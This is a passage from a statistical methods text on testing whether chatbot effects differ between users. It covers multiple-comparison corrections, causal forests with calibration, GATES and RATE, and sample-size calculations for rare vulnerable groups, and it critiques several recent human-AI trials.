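All three methods depend on the family, the set of tests the researcher counts together. This choice can matter a lot in trials such as *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 486 undergraduates to use a wellbeing app with a built-in chatbot for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The researchers tested whether the effects varied with demographics or initial mental health, and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons.

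They did not correct the average effects in their main table. Eight of the 11 p-values are below 0.05, ranging from 0.013 to 0.040, but none remains significant under any of the three corrections in a family of 11. Benjamini–Hochberg comes closest, with a limit of 0.036 for the eighth-smallest p-value, which is 0.040. Without the two clearest null results, for negative affect and vigour, this limit would rise to 0.044 and all eight results would remain significant.

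Eight p-values below 0.05 are far more than the 0.55 that chance alone would produce on average. The app probably had some benefit, although the outcomes overlap and three are components of another. The evidence for any particular benefit is weaker. The null result for moderators is also weak evidence that the app helps all students equally, because a trial that barely detects average effects will miss many differences between groups.

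Researchers should therefore choose the family of tests before they see the p-values, and base it on the claim they want to make. If they would report a vulnerable group found on any outcome, the family should include the tests for every outcome. If they named one outcome in advance as the basis for a decision, it is reasonable to include only the tests for that outcome.

### Twenty-five pairings of human and AI personality

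The largest experiment to test interactions of this kind used the five-by-five design described above. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 1,258 Americans a short Big Five questionnaire and then 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank with an AI agent. Separate coin flips decided whether the agent's prompt called for a high or low level of each of the five traits. The human-AI pairs produced 7,266 ads. Independent raters scored the text, the images and how likely the raters themselves were to click, and the researchers then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X.

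The article reports 25 interactions for each of ten outcomes: the three ratings, their average, two measures of teamwork and four measures of performance on X. That makes 250 tests, not counting those for productivity or for further moderators such as experience with AI. If no pairing mattered, about 12 or 13 of the 250 uncorrected p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance.

Ju and Aral pre-registered the analysis of pairings but did not predict which ones would matter. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg within families of related outcomes, arguing that Bonferroni would miss too many real effects in a study meant to describe a pattern. For the average quality rating, three pairings survived, all of them negative:

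| Person's trait | Agent's trait | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | below 0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | 0.01 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | 0.049 |

Ten of the 25 pairings survived correction on at least one of the three separate ratings, some with positive effects. This is hard to explain by chance alone, and somewhat surprising because the prompts changed the agents' manner only slightly. Measures of each trait in their messages differed by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations between the high and low versions.

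No single pairing remained significant for teamwork after correction. A joint test of whether all 25 interactions could be zero was significant for the social side of teamwork (p = 0.022) but not for the task side. A joint test counts as one test instead of 25, but it can't show which pairing is responsible.

The results on X depend heavily on which tests are corrected together as a family. Ju and Aral corrected each of the four X outcomes separately, in families of 25 tests. Only one pairing stayed significant: neurotic people working with neurotic agents made ads with a higher click-through rate (corrected p = 0.036). Because this was the only significant result, its uncorrected p-value must have been about 0.036/25 = 0.0014. In a single family of 100 tests, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0005, so this result would not have stayed significant.

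Ju and Aral's explanation of the results is less convincing than their statistics. They suggest that assertive or goal-driven people do worse with a compliant agent that rarely challenges their plans, but conscientious people wrote better text with conscientious agents. In the chat logs, agreeable agents working with conscientious people pushed back in 0.3% of messages, compared with 0.4% for less agreeable agents, a very small difference on which to base an explanation. They also conclude that pairing different traits works better than pairing the same trait. But the three strongest negative results all pair different traits, and the results that survived correction for extraverts with extraverted agents, conscientious people with conscientious agents and neurotic people with neurotic agents are all positive.

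As further support, they note that the neurotic–neurotic pairing led to more directive language, which their earlier work had linked to better click ratings. But that work, *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), analyzed the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### Errors that no correction removes

Corrections for multiple testing address only false positives that arise by chance. In a much smaller study, *Vibe Check* (2025), 150 people spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with a chatbot that had all five traits set low, medium or high. People rated the medium chatbot above the low one on all six measures, and above the high one on intelligence and likeability. Users whose personalities more closely matched the chatbot's also tended to give higher ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30.

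The match score depends on the arm as well as the user, though. Few people have extreme scores on all five traits, so the median match was 0.72 with the medium chatbot, 0.54 with the high one and 0.30 with the low one. If people prefer a moderate chatbot, match and ratings will be correlated even if matching makes no difference. Once the researchers controlled for the arm, none of the five coefficients they reported for match had a p-value below 0.05. The lowest were 0.076 for perceived intelligence and 0.084 for trust. For trust, they also tested whether match improved the model's fit and called its contribution significant at p = 0.049, although it would not be significant after a correction for even two outcomes.

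The study then correlated the mismatch on each trait with each rating, which makes 30 tests. Sixteen of the uncorrected p-values are below 0.05. Thirteen would remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, and two under either Bonferroni or Holm. Even the 13 aren't strong evidence for matching, because these correlations don't control for the arm either. Sorting users into clusters by mismatch has the same problem. In the "Globally-Misaligned" cluster, 98% of the users had the low chatbot, so comparing it with the others largely repeats the comparison between arms. Even so, Northeastern Global News' *People prefer to talk to chatbots that share similar personality traits* reported the benefit of matching as clear.

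A better test would use the user's own traits as moderators, as Ju and Aral did. This would avoid mistaking a chatbot's general popularity, or a user's tendency to rate generously, for a good match.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have one of three kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence and problematic use. In exploratory analyses, people with stronger tendencies towards emotional attachment were lonelier at the end, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it.

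These results describe who scored worst, not who was affected most, and using the chatbot can itself change how much people trust it.

Fang and colleagues tested 16 interactions between the arm and the time people spent chatting each day, covering two voices and two kinds of conversation for each of four outcomes. Heavy use was more strongly linked to reduced socializing (p = 0.003) and problematic use (p = 0.002) with the neutral voice than with text, and both results remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all 16. But the arm affected how long people chatted, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice, so comparing heavy users across arms is no longer a randomized comparison.

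### A moderator found afterwards

In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot that challenges people's negative beliefs about a past relationship. They assigned 254 adults either to one session with it or to surveys only. After a week, scores on a breakup distress scale had fallen 5.4 points more in the chatbot group than in the control group.

None of the pre-registered moderators was significant, with p-values ranging from 0.165 for attachment anxiety to 0.807 for time since the breakup. Initial distress wasn't significant either (p = 0.101). The researchers then tested demographic characteristics they hadn't planned to test, and found larger effects among men (p = 0.003) and younger people (p = 0.044). Among people who completed the follow-up, distress fell by 14.7 points in men who used the chatbot and 3.3 in men who did not, an estimated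 effect of 11.4 points. For women, the figures were 7.4 and 3.8, an estimated effect of 3.6 points.

After correction for the nine reported moderators, the result for sex remains significant under every method, with a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of 0.027, but the result for age is not significant under any. The result for sex would remain significant under Bonferroni with up to 16 tests. Its significance therefore depends on how many other characteristics the researchers tried, or would have tried if they had found no effect for sex, and nobody can count these reliably for an unplanned test. Even the planned list is uncertain, because the paper's methods section lists who ended the relationship as a moderator, while the results replace it with whether the participant was in a new relationship.

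Only 21 men in the chatbot group completed the follow-up, and about a third of all participants dropped out. Menzel and colleagues rightly say that the demographic results should be used only to generate hypotheses.

### Why the largest effect is usually too large

Even if the chatbot does help men more, the true difference is probably smaller than the estimated 7.8 points. A p-value of 0.003 implies a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the estimate had to exceed about 5 points to be significant. If the true difference is 3 points, a trial of this size will find a significant difference in men's favor only when its estimate is too high.

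In the invented trial with 2,000 users, the true interaction between warmth and severe loneliness is 8 points, and the standard error of its estimate is 4.1. An estimate must exceed 8.0 points to be significant, which happens in about half of all such trials. The significant estimates average 11.3 points, an exaggeration of about 40%. The estimates are unbiased across all trials, but looking only at the significant ones introduces bias because it selects trials in which chance pushed the estimate up.

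Correcting for multiple tests gives better evidence that an interaction exists, but makes the estimate of its size even worse. The Bonferroni threshold for 25 tests is 0.002, so an estimate must exceed 12.7 points to count as significant. Only about 13% of the trials would reach that, and their estimates would average 14.7 points.

Picking the largest estimate has a similar effect even without a significance test. In the same trial, a causal tree that searched 20 irrelevant characteristics could easily find a gap of 3.5 points between two halves of the users. A developer who trusted that number would expect personalization to bring a benefit that doesn't exist. Shrinking the estimates towards zero, as a Bayesian causal forest does, reduces the exaggeration. Estimating the gap again on new data avoids it, provided the researcher reports the result whatever it is.

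### Searching first, testing later

There is still a good case for searching widely, because researchers can't pre-register a moderator that nobody has thought of. The breakup trial would have produced no leads if Menzel and colleagues had stopped at their planned list. Ju and Aral similarly argue for testing all 25 pairings, because a targeted trial requires knowing which pairings are worth targeting. When the aim is to find users whom a chatbot may harm, missing a real group can also be worse than following up a false lead. A developer might then reasonably accept a false discovery rate of 20% in the first search, as long as nobody changes the chatbot based on that search alone.

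Other studies can help researchers decide which findings to pursue. Ju and Aral found that extraverted people wrote better text with extraverted agents. Mint's *Is your AI changing who you are?* describes a separate 2026 study in which extraverts felt closer to an AI that used extraverted language, with no equivalent evidence for introverts. Neither study confirms the other, because closeness and text quality are different outcomes, but pairing extraverted users with extraverted agents is a more promising candidate than a pairing supported by only one experiment.

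A later team can test an exploratory finding only if the first team reports exactly what it did. That means listing every moderator, outcome and cut-off it examined, including those that yielded no finding, and giving each interaction with a confidence interval and its corrected and uncorrected p-values. Statements such as "significant in men but not in women" can't replace the interaction estimate, because the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Ju and Aral published their data, their code and a table showing which analyses they had pre-registered.

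The first team can also propose a hypothesis for the next team to test. For the breakup chatbot, it might be that one session, compared with surveys alone, reduces breakup distress at seven days more in men than in women. The new trial would test that one interaction in everyone it randomized, with a plan for handling missing answers. It should recruit enough men to detect a difference of perhaps 4 points, because a trial designed around the original estimate of 7.8 would probably be too small.

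## Testing what a causal forest finds: an AI co-writing trial

A causal forest automatically searches for moderators by trying thousands of ways to divide users. It estimates an effect for each user but doesn't produce a list of p-values that Holm's method or Benjamini–Hochberg could correct. Researchers therefore have to test its predictions as a whole, on users whose own scores weren't used to make those predictions.

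### Why a histogram proves nothing

An analysis often starts with a histogram of the estimated effects, which is nearly always wide. Suppose warmth adds 2 points of reliance for everyone, and each estimate effectively rests on about 100 users. With a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 4 points. Typically, about 31% of users would still have a negative estimate, and about 2% would have one above 10 points. Estimates for similar users share much of the same error, so the histogram could even have a second peak that looks like a vulnerable group.

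In *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) simulated 1,000 people and a treatment that had no effect on any of them. A random forest trained on half the people still predicted clearly different effects for different people. When the researchers sorted the other half into groups by predicted effect and measured the effect in each group, the estimates were much closer to zero.

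Athey and Wager (2019) point out in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* that a forest's estimates can vary between users without being any better than assigning every user the average effect. Unless the estimates are better than the average, they give no basis for treating users differently.

### The calibration test: are the predicted differences real?

Let τ̂(X) be the predicted effect on a user whose score played no part in the prediction, and τ̄ the mean of these predictions. As before, m̂(X) is the score expected whichever arm the user is in, and e is the probability of being in the warm arm. The calibration test fits the regression

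Y − m̂(X) = b₁ τ̄(T − e) + b₂ (τ̂(X) − τ̄)(T − e) + noise.

If the average prediction is right, b₁ is 1. The coefficient b₂ shows how much of the predicted variation is real. Chernozhukov and colleagues, whose work inspired the test, show that on held-out data

b₂ = Cov(τ(X), τ̂(X)) / Var(τ̂(X)).

In the invented trial, the true effects have a variance of 3.04. If the predictions equal the true effects plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, b₂ is 3.04/(3.04 + 16), or 0.16. When two users' predicted effects differ by 10 points, their true effects then differ by 1.6 points on average. If b₂ is zero, either warmth affects everyone equally or the forest has missed the differences, and the test can't distinguish these cases.

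Athey and Wager ran the test on simulated data modeled on a study of 10,391 students in 76 schools. The histogram of estimated effects was spread out, but b₂ was not significant once they accounted for similarities among students in the same school. They used out-of-bag predictions, so each student's estimate came only from trees that had not used data from that student's school. They cautioned that no large-sample theory yet justified the p-value. A chatbot trial that scores many conversations per person likewise needs to account for similarities among each person's conversations.

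### GATES and CLAN: how large is the effect in each predicted group, and who is in it?

A developer may find group effects easier to use than b₂. The method called GATES, for sorted group average treatment effects, ranks held-out users by predicted effect and cuts the ranking into groups. It then estimates

γₖ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | τ̂(X) falls in group k].

In a randomized trial, the simplest estimate of a group's effect is its mean outcome in the warm arm minus its mean outcome in the plain arm. The predictions are used only to sort people into groups. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) does not assume that the effects rise from one group to the next, so the estimates can show that the predictions ranked people badly.

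Classification analysis, or CLAN, then compares the average characteristics of the most and least affected groups, for example their mean loneliness:

E[X | most affected group] − E[X | least affected group].

Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry*, applied both ideas to estimate how much high combat stress raised the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) among 2,542 American soldiers deployed to Afghanistan. They trained a forest on 60% of the soldiers and sorted the other 40% into quarters by predicted effect. The estimated effect was close to zero in the bottom quarter and large in the top one, where soldiers had reported more anxiety and other symptoms before deployment. Nobody had randomized combat stress, so these estimates also depend on the researchers having measured everything that mattered.

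Quarters are too coarse to detect a small vulnerable group. If 800 users of the invented trial are held out, 40 of them are vulnerable. Even a perfect ranking would put those 40 in a top quarter of 200 users, where the average effect is 3.6 points, compared with 2 in the other quarters. The difference between the top and bottom quarters would then be 1.6 points, with a standard error of 4. Comparing the top 5% with everyone else would show the full difference of 8 points, but with a standard error of about 6.5.

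### RATE: does the ranking find the most affected users?

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, avoid the choice of a single cut-off. For any share u of users at the top of the ranking, they define

TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top share u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

which is how far the effect in that top share exceeds the average effect. (TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic.) A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of this curve:

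RATE = ∫₀¹ α(u) TOC(u) du.

Setting α(u) = 1 gives the area under the curve, called AUTOC. Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, which marketers use. Both are zero if the ranking is unrelated to the effects.

The choice between AUTOC and the Qini coefficient matters when the vulnerable group is small. With a perfect ranking in the invented trial, TOC is 7.6 points for the top 5% and then falls towards zero, giving an AUTOC of 1.2 and a Qini coefficient of 0.19. If the same variance in effects is spread more evenly, so that half the users have an effect 3.5 points larger than the other half, the AUTOC is again 1.2 but the Qini coefficient rises to 0.44. With 800 held-out users, the standard errors are about 1.4 and 0.41 respectively. Relative to its standard error, AUTOC is therefore larger for the small group and Qini for the broad one, though neither would be significant in a trial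 of this size.

In the soldiers' data, the AUTOC was 0.063 with a standard error of 0.028 (p = 0.02). Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant variation in effects in two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, but found clear variation in a large marketing trial.

RATE can evaluate any ranking, including one made without machine learning. Sverdrup and colleagues ranked the soldiers by the sum of their symptoms in the 30 days before the first survey. That ranking's AUTOC was 0.068, indistinguishable from that of a forest given 410 characteristics. Before trusting a complicated ranking, a chatbot developer should compare it with a simple one, such as a ranking by loneliness score.

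### The best linear projection: which characteristics go with larger effects?

The best linear projection summarizes the conditional effect as a straight-line function of a few named moderators Z. It chooses α and β to minimize

E[(τ(X) − α − βZ)²].

The analyst can't observe τ(X), so they regress the DR-learner's pseudo-outcome φ on Z. In a trial, φ averages to the true effect, so a significant β is evidence about the moderator, as c₃ is in a plain regression. It doesn't show that the forest's predictions are accurate.

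Correlated moderators make the coefficients hard to interpret. In separate projections, each of four symptom scores significantly predicted a larger effect of combat stress, by 4 or 5 percentage points per unit. In a joint projection, none was significant, and the coefficient for the total symptom score changed sign. The scores overlapped, with correlations of up to 0.85.

### Splitting the data without wasting it

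The calibration test, GATES and RATE all need predictions from models fitted without the users being tested. Honest splitting within the forest does not ensure this, because each user's score still influences that user's prediction.

The simplest solution is to split the data once at random, but the result then depends on the split, and a researcher could try several splits and report the best. Fixing the random seed in advance prevents that selection, though the resulting split may still be an unusual one. Chernozhukov and colleagues instead repeat the analysis over many splits and report the median estimate. To allow for the splitting, they double the median p-value and treat the median of the 95% intervals as only a 90% interval.

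Cross-fitting uses the data more fully. With five folds, a trial of 2,000 users yields five forests, each trained on 1,600 users and tested on the other 400, so testing covers every user. But each user also helps train the forests that predict for other folds, so the folds' results are not independent. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proved that averages over such splits still approach a normal distribution under weak conditions. However, the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow for some features of conditional effects, and in some cases where the fitted model approaches a constant. The second problem matters for chatbot trials because a good forest may well predict almost the same effect for everyone. Fava offers intervals that account for the dependence, and in simulations based on a charitable-giving experiment, his approach detected varying effects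 more often than earlier methods.

### The As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments that used pre-registered causal forests. The treatment was a co-writing system, not a personality trait, but a trial of warmth would use the same design: random assignment, a questionnaire beforehand and outcomes on numerical scales. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives after a policy failure, while the AI suggested how to continue. In the first experiment's scenario (1,007 people), cuts to science funding had delayed a medical appointment by 14 months. In the second (894 people), a cyberattack had disabled satellites.

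Each experiment had two control groups: the vignette group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the placebo group used the same writing system for an unrelated story, such as meeting a celebrity. The main outcome was closeness, or how relevant and concrete the issue felt. Co-writing raised closeness by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with the vignette, and by 0.80 and 0.90 compared with the placebo.

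The researchers grew a separate forest of 2,000 honest trees for each outcome and each control arm, with automatic tuning. They projected the effects onto 13 moderators for the vignette comparisons and 17 for the placebo comparisons. Greater familiarity with the topic predicted a smaller effect on closeness relative to the placebo (B = −0.36 for science funding and −0.27 for satellites, in standard deviations of closeness per standard deviation of familiarity). Only these two coefficients remained significant after a false discovery rate correction within each forest.

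Of the 120 coefficients across both experiments, 118 remain after leaving out those two. Seven of these had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about six. Greater personal distress predicted a smaller effect compared with the placebo in the first experiment and a larger effect compared with the vignette in the second. Higher income predicted a smaller effect only once. Age is more promising because its coefficient for the effect compared with the placebo was −0.21 in both experiments, and the average of the two has a standard error of about 0.06. Although neither result survived correction, age deserves its own test.

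The supplement calls the forest estimates exploratory. A pre-registered analysis can still be exploratory, because registering a search does not mean predicting its results. Familiarity is an exception, since the researchers had separately predicted smaller effects among people who already knew the topic.

### Moderators that the treatment could change

Four of the 17 moderators in the placebo comparison describe the writing: the number of AI suggestions received, the length of the story, the share of suggestions accepted and the share of words the AI wrote. People writing about a satellite attack may write more, or accept more help, than they would have if writing about a celebrity. The forest then compares people whose stories turned out similar, which undoes part of the randomization.

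This can also distort the coefficients of moderators measured beforehand. Suppose co-writing adds a total of 1 point of closeness for everyone. People who know the topic write stories of the same length in either arm, but co-writing makes newcomers' stories 100 words longer, and each extra 100 words adds half a point of closeness. Comparing stories of equal length removes that half-point from the newcomers' estimate. The estimated effect is then 1 point for people who know the topic and 0.5 for newcomers, so familiarity seems to double the effect even though the total effect is the same for both groups.

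Using the known assignment probability would not remove this bias, because assignment is no longer random among people with similar stories. None of the 16 coefficients on these four moderators was significant, but the others could still be biased. The values of −0.36 and −0.27 are therefore unreliable as measures of size.

The conclusion about familiarity doesn't depend on them, however. Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared people who rated their familiarity at 1 or 2 out of 7 with everyone else, using no information from the writing. The table shows effects on closeness in standard deviations:

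| Experiment | Control arm | Low familiarity | Higher familiarity | Forest projection (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Placebo | 1.09 | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| Satellites | Placebo | 1.22 | 0.62 | −0.27 |
| Science funding | Vignette | 0.55 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| Satellites | Vignette | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.07 |

Relative to the placebo, the two groups differ by 0.57 and 0.60, and each difference is about four standard errors from zero. This pre-registered comparison is stronger evidence than the forest's results, and a plain regression could have produced it.

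For satellites, co-writing raised closeness more than the vignette did, but by about as much for newcomers (0.40) as for everyone else (0.37). The extra gain among newcomers in the placebo comparison may therefore come from any vivid material on an unfamiliar topic, not from co-writing in particular. For science funding, the simple comparison shows a difference of 0.39, about three standard errors from zero, but the projection shows no significant difference. The projection adjusts for 12 other moderators and assumes a straight line, and either could explain the discrepancy. A trial that compared a warm chatbot only with no chatbot would have the same weakness as the placebo comparison, because a response to chatbots in general could be mistaken for a response to warmth.

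The paper reports no calibration test, GATES or RATE, so it is unclear whether the forests could rank new participants better than a single question about familiarity. It plots smooth curves through the forests' predictions, but the shaded bands show uncertainty about the curve, not about the effect on any one participant.

### Published forests for chatbot personality

A narrow search found no published causal forest for a chatbot personality trait. It covered one preprint archive from January 2025 onwards and returned seven experiments on chatbot personality, none of which appeared to use a forest. Two of them show the usual approach. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and one other feature, and fitted a linear model with the user's Big Five traits, AI literacy and frequency of AI use as controls. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot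 and tested interactions between the chatbot's own traits. Neither analysis shows whether a trait's effect differs between users. The controls in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues don't show this either.

That trial is a good candidate for a first causal forest analysis because it randomized a trait and surveyed its many participants before the first conversation.

### What to fix before growing the forest

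A forest leaves more choices open than a regression, so its pre-registration has to be more detailed. Athey and Wager suggest that an analysis developed on simulated data could serve as the plan for the real data. Researchers can then write and run the whole program before they see any outcomes. For a trial of warmth, the plan might read:

| To fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Covariates | Twelve sign-up questions, all answered before assignment; nothing from the conversations |
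| Outcome and comparison | Reliance on day 28, warm against plain; a stated rule for missing answers |
| Forest | Software version, 2,000 honest trees, a minimum share of users on each side of a split, known assignment probability of 0.5, default settings, random seed |
| Splitting | Five folds, repeated 100 times, with a named method for combining the results |
| Main test | AUTOC for the forest's ranking, at the 5% level |
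| Secondary tests | Effects in the top tenth and the rest; projection onto loneliness, age and AI use, with Holm's correction |
| Decision | If the AUTOC is significantly positive and the estimated effect in the top tenth exceeds 5 points, run a second trial on such users; otherwise treat the search as having found no usable group |

Automatic tuning is as acceptable as default settings, provided the plan names the procedure and the tuning never uses the test data. Sverdrup and colleagues suggest trying several methods and comparing them by AUTOC, but the highest AUTOC will tend to be an overestimate, just as the largest of several estimated effects tends to be. The chosen method therefore needs to be tested on data that wasn't used to choose it.

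The plan should also specify what would change it. The registration for the As-If Machine discussed combining both experiments in one forest, but the researchers dropped the idea after seeing that the moderators' coefficients agreed poorly between experiments (correlations ranged from −0.41 to 0.54). They disclosed this, and their reason was sensible. A rule written beforehand, such as a minimum correlation for pooling, would have kept the results from influencing the choice.

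## How many vulnerable users a trial needs

A careful plan can't make up for having too few vulnerable users. Researchers can work out how many they need before recruiting anyone, because the calculation requires only the spread of the scores, the share of users who are vulnerable, and how large a difference in the personality's effect between vulnerable users and others would matter.

### Standard errors and the factor of four

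Suppose a trial assigns N users equally to a warm and a plain arm, and scores have a standard deviation of σ. The mean of n scores has a variance of σ²/n. Each arm has N/2 users, so the variance of the estimated effect is

σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N,

and its standard error is 2σ/√N. For the 2,000 users of the invented trial, with σ = 20, that is 0.9 points.

The same formula works within a group. If a share p of users is vulnerable, the estimated effect on them has a standard error of 2σ/√(pN), or 4.0 points for 100 vulnerable users. For the other 1,900 it is 0.9. The two estimates come from different people, so the variance of their difference, the interaction, is the sum of their variances:

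4σ²/(pN) + 4σ²/((1 − p)N) = 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N).

Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013) derive the same expression in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor*. Here it equals 16.8, and its square root gives a standard error of 4.1 points. The vulnerable group contributes 16.0 of the 16.8, so adding more of the other users would barely reduce the standard error.

When the two groups are equal in size, p(1 − p) is 1/4 and the interaction's standard error is 4σ/√N, twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many users, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect requires four times the sample. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) confirmed this in simulations, where a trial with 80% power for the average effect had only 29% power for an interaction of the same size.

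More generally, the sample must grow by a factor of

(average effect / interaction)² / (p(1 − p)).

With equal groups, detecting an interaction one fifth as large as the average effect takes 100 times the sample needed to detect the average effect, which matches the simulations in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001). In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) takes half the average effect as a reasonable default size for an interaction, which gives the factor of 16. For an interaction of that size, a trial with 80% power for the average effect has 10% power, and the estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true value.

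A trial needs even more users when the vulnerable group is small. If 5% of users are vulnerable, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes 21 times the sample needed to detect the average effect, compared with four times if half of users are vulnerable. The invented trial needs only 1.9 times the sample because its interaction of 8 points is more than three times its average effect of 2.4.

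### From 785 users to 280,000

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true interaction in the invented trial is 8/4.1 = 1.95 standard errors, so about half of such trials would detect it. For 80% power, the true interaction must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Writing θ for the interaction and solving for N gives

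N = 4σ² × 2.80² / (p(1 − p)θ²) = 4 × 400 × 7.85 / (64 p(1 − p)) = 196 / (p(1 − p)).

| Share of the sample that is vulnerable | Users needed for 80% power | Vulnerable users among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 785 | 392 |
| 5% | 4,100 | 207 |
| 0.5% | 39,000 | 197 |
| 0.07% | 280,000 | 196 |

Unless researchers deliberately recruit vulnerable users, the trial needs about 200 of them, however rare they are. The rarer they are, the more people must take part for the trial to include 200. A company can estimate what share of its users are vulnerable from records of real use.

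These figures assume a single planned test. With 20 moderators and a Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each p-value falls to 0.0025, or 3.02 standard errors. The multiplier rises from 2.80² = 7.85 to (3.02 + 0.84)² = 14.9, and the number of users needed rises from 4,100 to about 7,900.

The required sample size depends most on the assumed interaction. Eight points, or 0.4 standard deviations, is a generous assumption. Detecting an interaction of 4 points would take four times as many users, about 16,500 at 5% prevalence. Overestimating prevalence also reduces power, which falls from 80% to 59% if only 3% of the 4,100 users turn out to be vulnerable. Reichmann and colleagues found that setting a quota for each group prevents this loss, but the trial must turn people away once a quota is full.

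A developer deciding whether to give vulnerable users the plain version may need to know only the effect of warmth on those users, not the interaction. In this example that effect is 10 points, and detecting it with 80% power takes 4 × 400 × 7.85/10² = 126 users, all of them vulnerable. The trial would not show whether other users respond differently, but which version to give them is a separate decision.

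### What estimators do with a rare group

Each tree in a causal forest uses only about 25 of the trial's 100 vulnerable users to choose its splits. By default, the software package grf also rejects splits that put less than about 5% of a group on one side, according to its guide by grf-labs. The share of users who are severely lonely is right at that limit, so roughly half the trees couldn't split on severe loneliness first, even if that were the best split.

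Even the trees that can split on severe loneliness may split on another characteristic instead. The splitting score penalizes unbalanced splits, as Hou and Fernández-Loría note. Among the 500 users available for choosing splits, an irrelevant yes/no characteristic scores 3.2 on average by chance. The real difference adds 3.04 to the score for severe loneliness if 5% of users are vulnerable, but only 0.32 if 0.5% are. In the second case, the tree is barely more likely to split on severe loneliness than on an irrelevant characteristic.

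A tree without that split averages the lonely users with everyone else and assigns them an effect of about 2.4 points. If 30% of trees separate them, the forest's estimate for them will be around 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 4.7 points, less than half the true effect.

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Persson, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check for bias in a model's group averages. The check averages the model's predictions within a group and subtracts the simple difference in means between the arms for that group. In a small simulated experiment with two groups, causal forests and the S-, T-, X- and DR-learners all got the group averages wrong, even though the models included group membership as an input. The penalties that keep a model simple can remove or weaken such an input.

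The check runs into the same shortage of data. In the example the forest is 5.3 points too low, but the difference in means for 100 vulnerable users has a standard error of 4, so a test would detect the error only about a quarter of the time. Subtracting the whole estimated error can overcorrect, particularly in small groups. Persson and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction γ of it. If b is the true error and s the standard error of its estimate, the fraction that minimizes the expected squared error is

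γ = b² / (b² + s²),

or 0.64 here. That would raise the average estimate for vulnerable users from 4.7 to 8.1. Nobody knows b in practice, though, so researchers have to estimate γ from the same noisy comparison.

A simple difference in means avoids this bias but gives very wide intervals. With 2,000 users and 0.5% prevalence, the 95% interval for the interaction extends about 25 points on either side of the estimate. At 0.07% prevalence, around three quarters of trials this size would have no vulnerable users in at least one arm, so any estimate for vulnerable users would be extrapolated from other people.

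### When "no difference" means that none was visible

Suppose the invented trial reports an interaction of 3 points with p = 0.46. The 95% interval runs from −5 to 11, so the result is compatible with both no difference and the true difference of 8. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* sensibly advises researchers to specify the smallest interaction that would matter, without looking at the observed one, and calculate the power to detect it. A null result counts as evidence against a moderator only if that power was high.

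By this standard, even the largest chatbot trials provide little information about small groups. The main comparison by Kirk and colleagues involved about 1,600 people. If a group made up 5% of them, the trial would have 80% power to detect only interactions of at least 0.64 standard deviations, without adjustment for earlier scores.

Testing each group separately does not solve the problem. If warmth adds 2 points for everyone, the invented trial has a 54% chance of finding a significant effect among the 1,900 other users but not among the 100 vulnerable ones. A careless reader would conclude that warmth has no effect on vulnerable users. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guidance for a widely used trial-reporting standard, recommends reporting the estimated difference between groups with a confidence interval, not only a p-value.

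Cautious search methods have the same limitation. In *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference*, Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026) reanalyzed an HIV trial in which standard tests had found no interaction. Their method reported no subgroups, while competing tree methods reported several. That caution is welcome, but they acknowledge that their method detects only large contrasts at the noise levels of clinical trials.

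### Recruiting more vulnerable users

The most effective remedy is to make vulnerable users half of the sample, which cuts the required sample from 4,100 users to 785. Researchers still have to find 392 vulnerable people, which requires screening about 7,850 people at 5% prevalence and ten times as many at 0.5%. A questionnaire costs far less than a month in a trial, so the extra screening is usually worthwhile unless the group is extremely rare.

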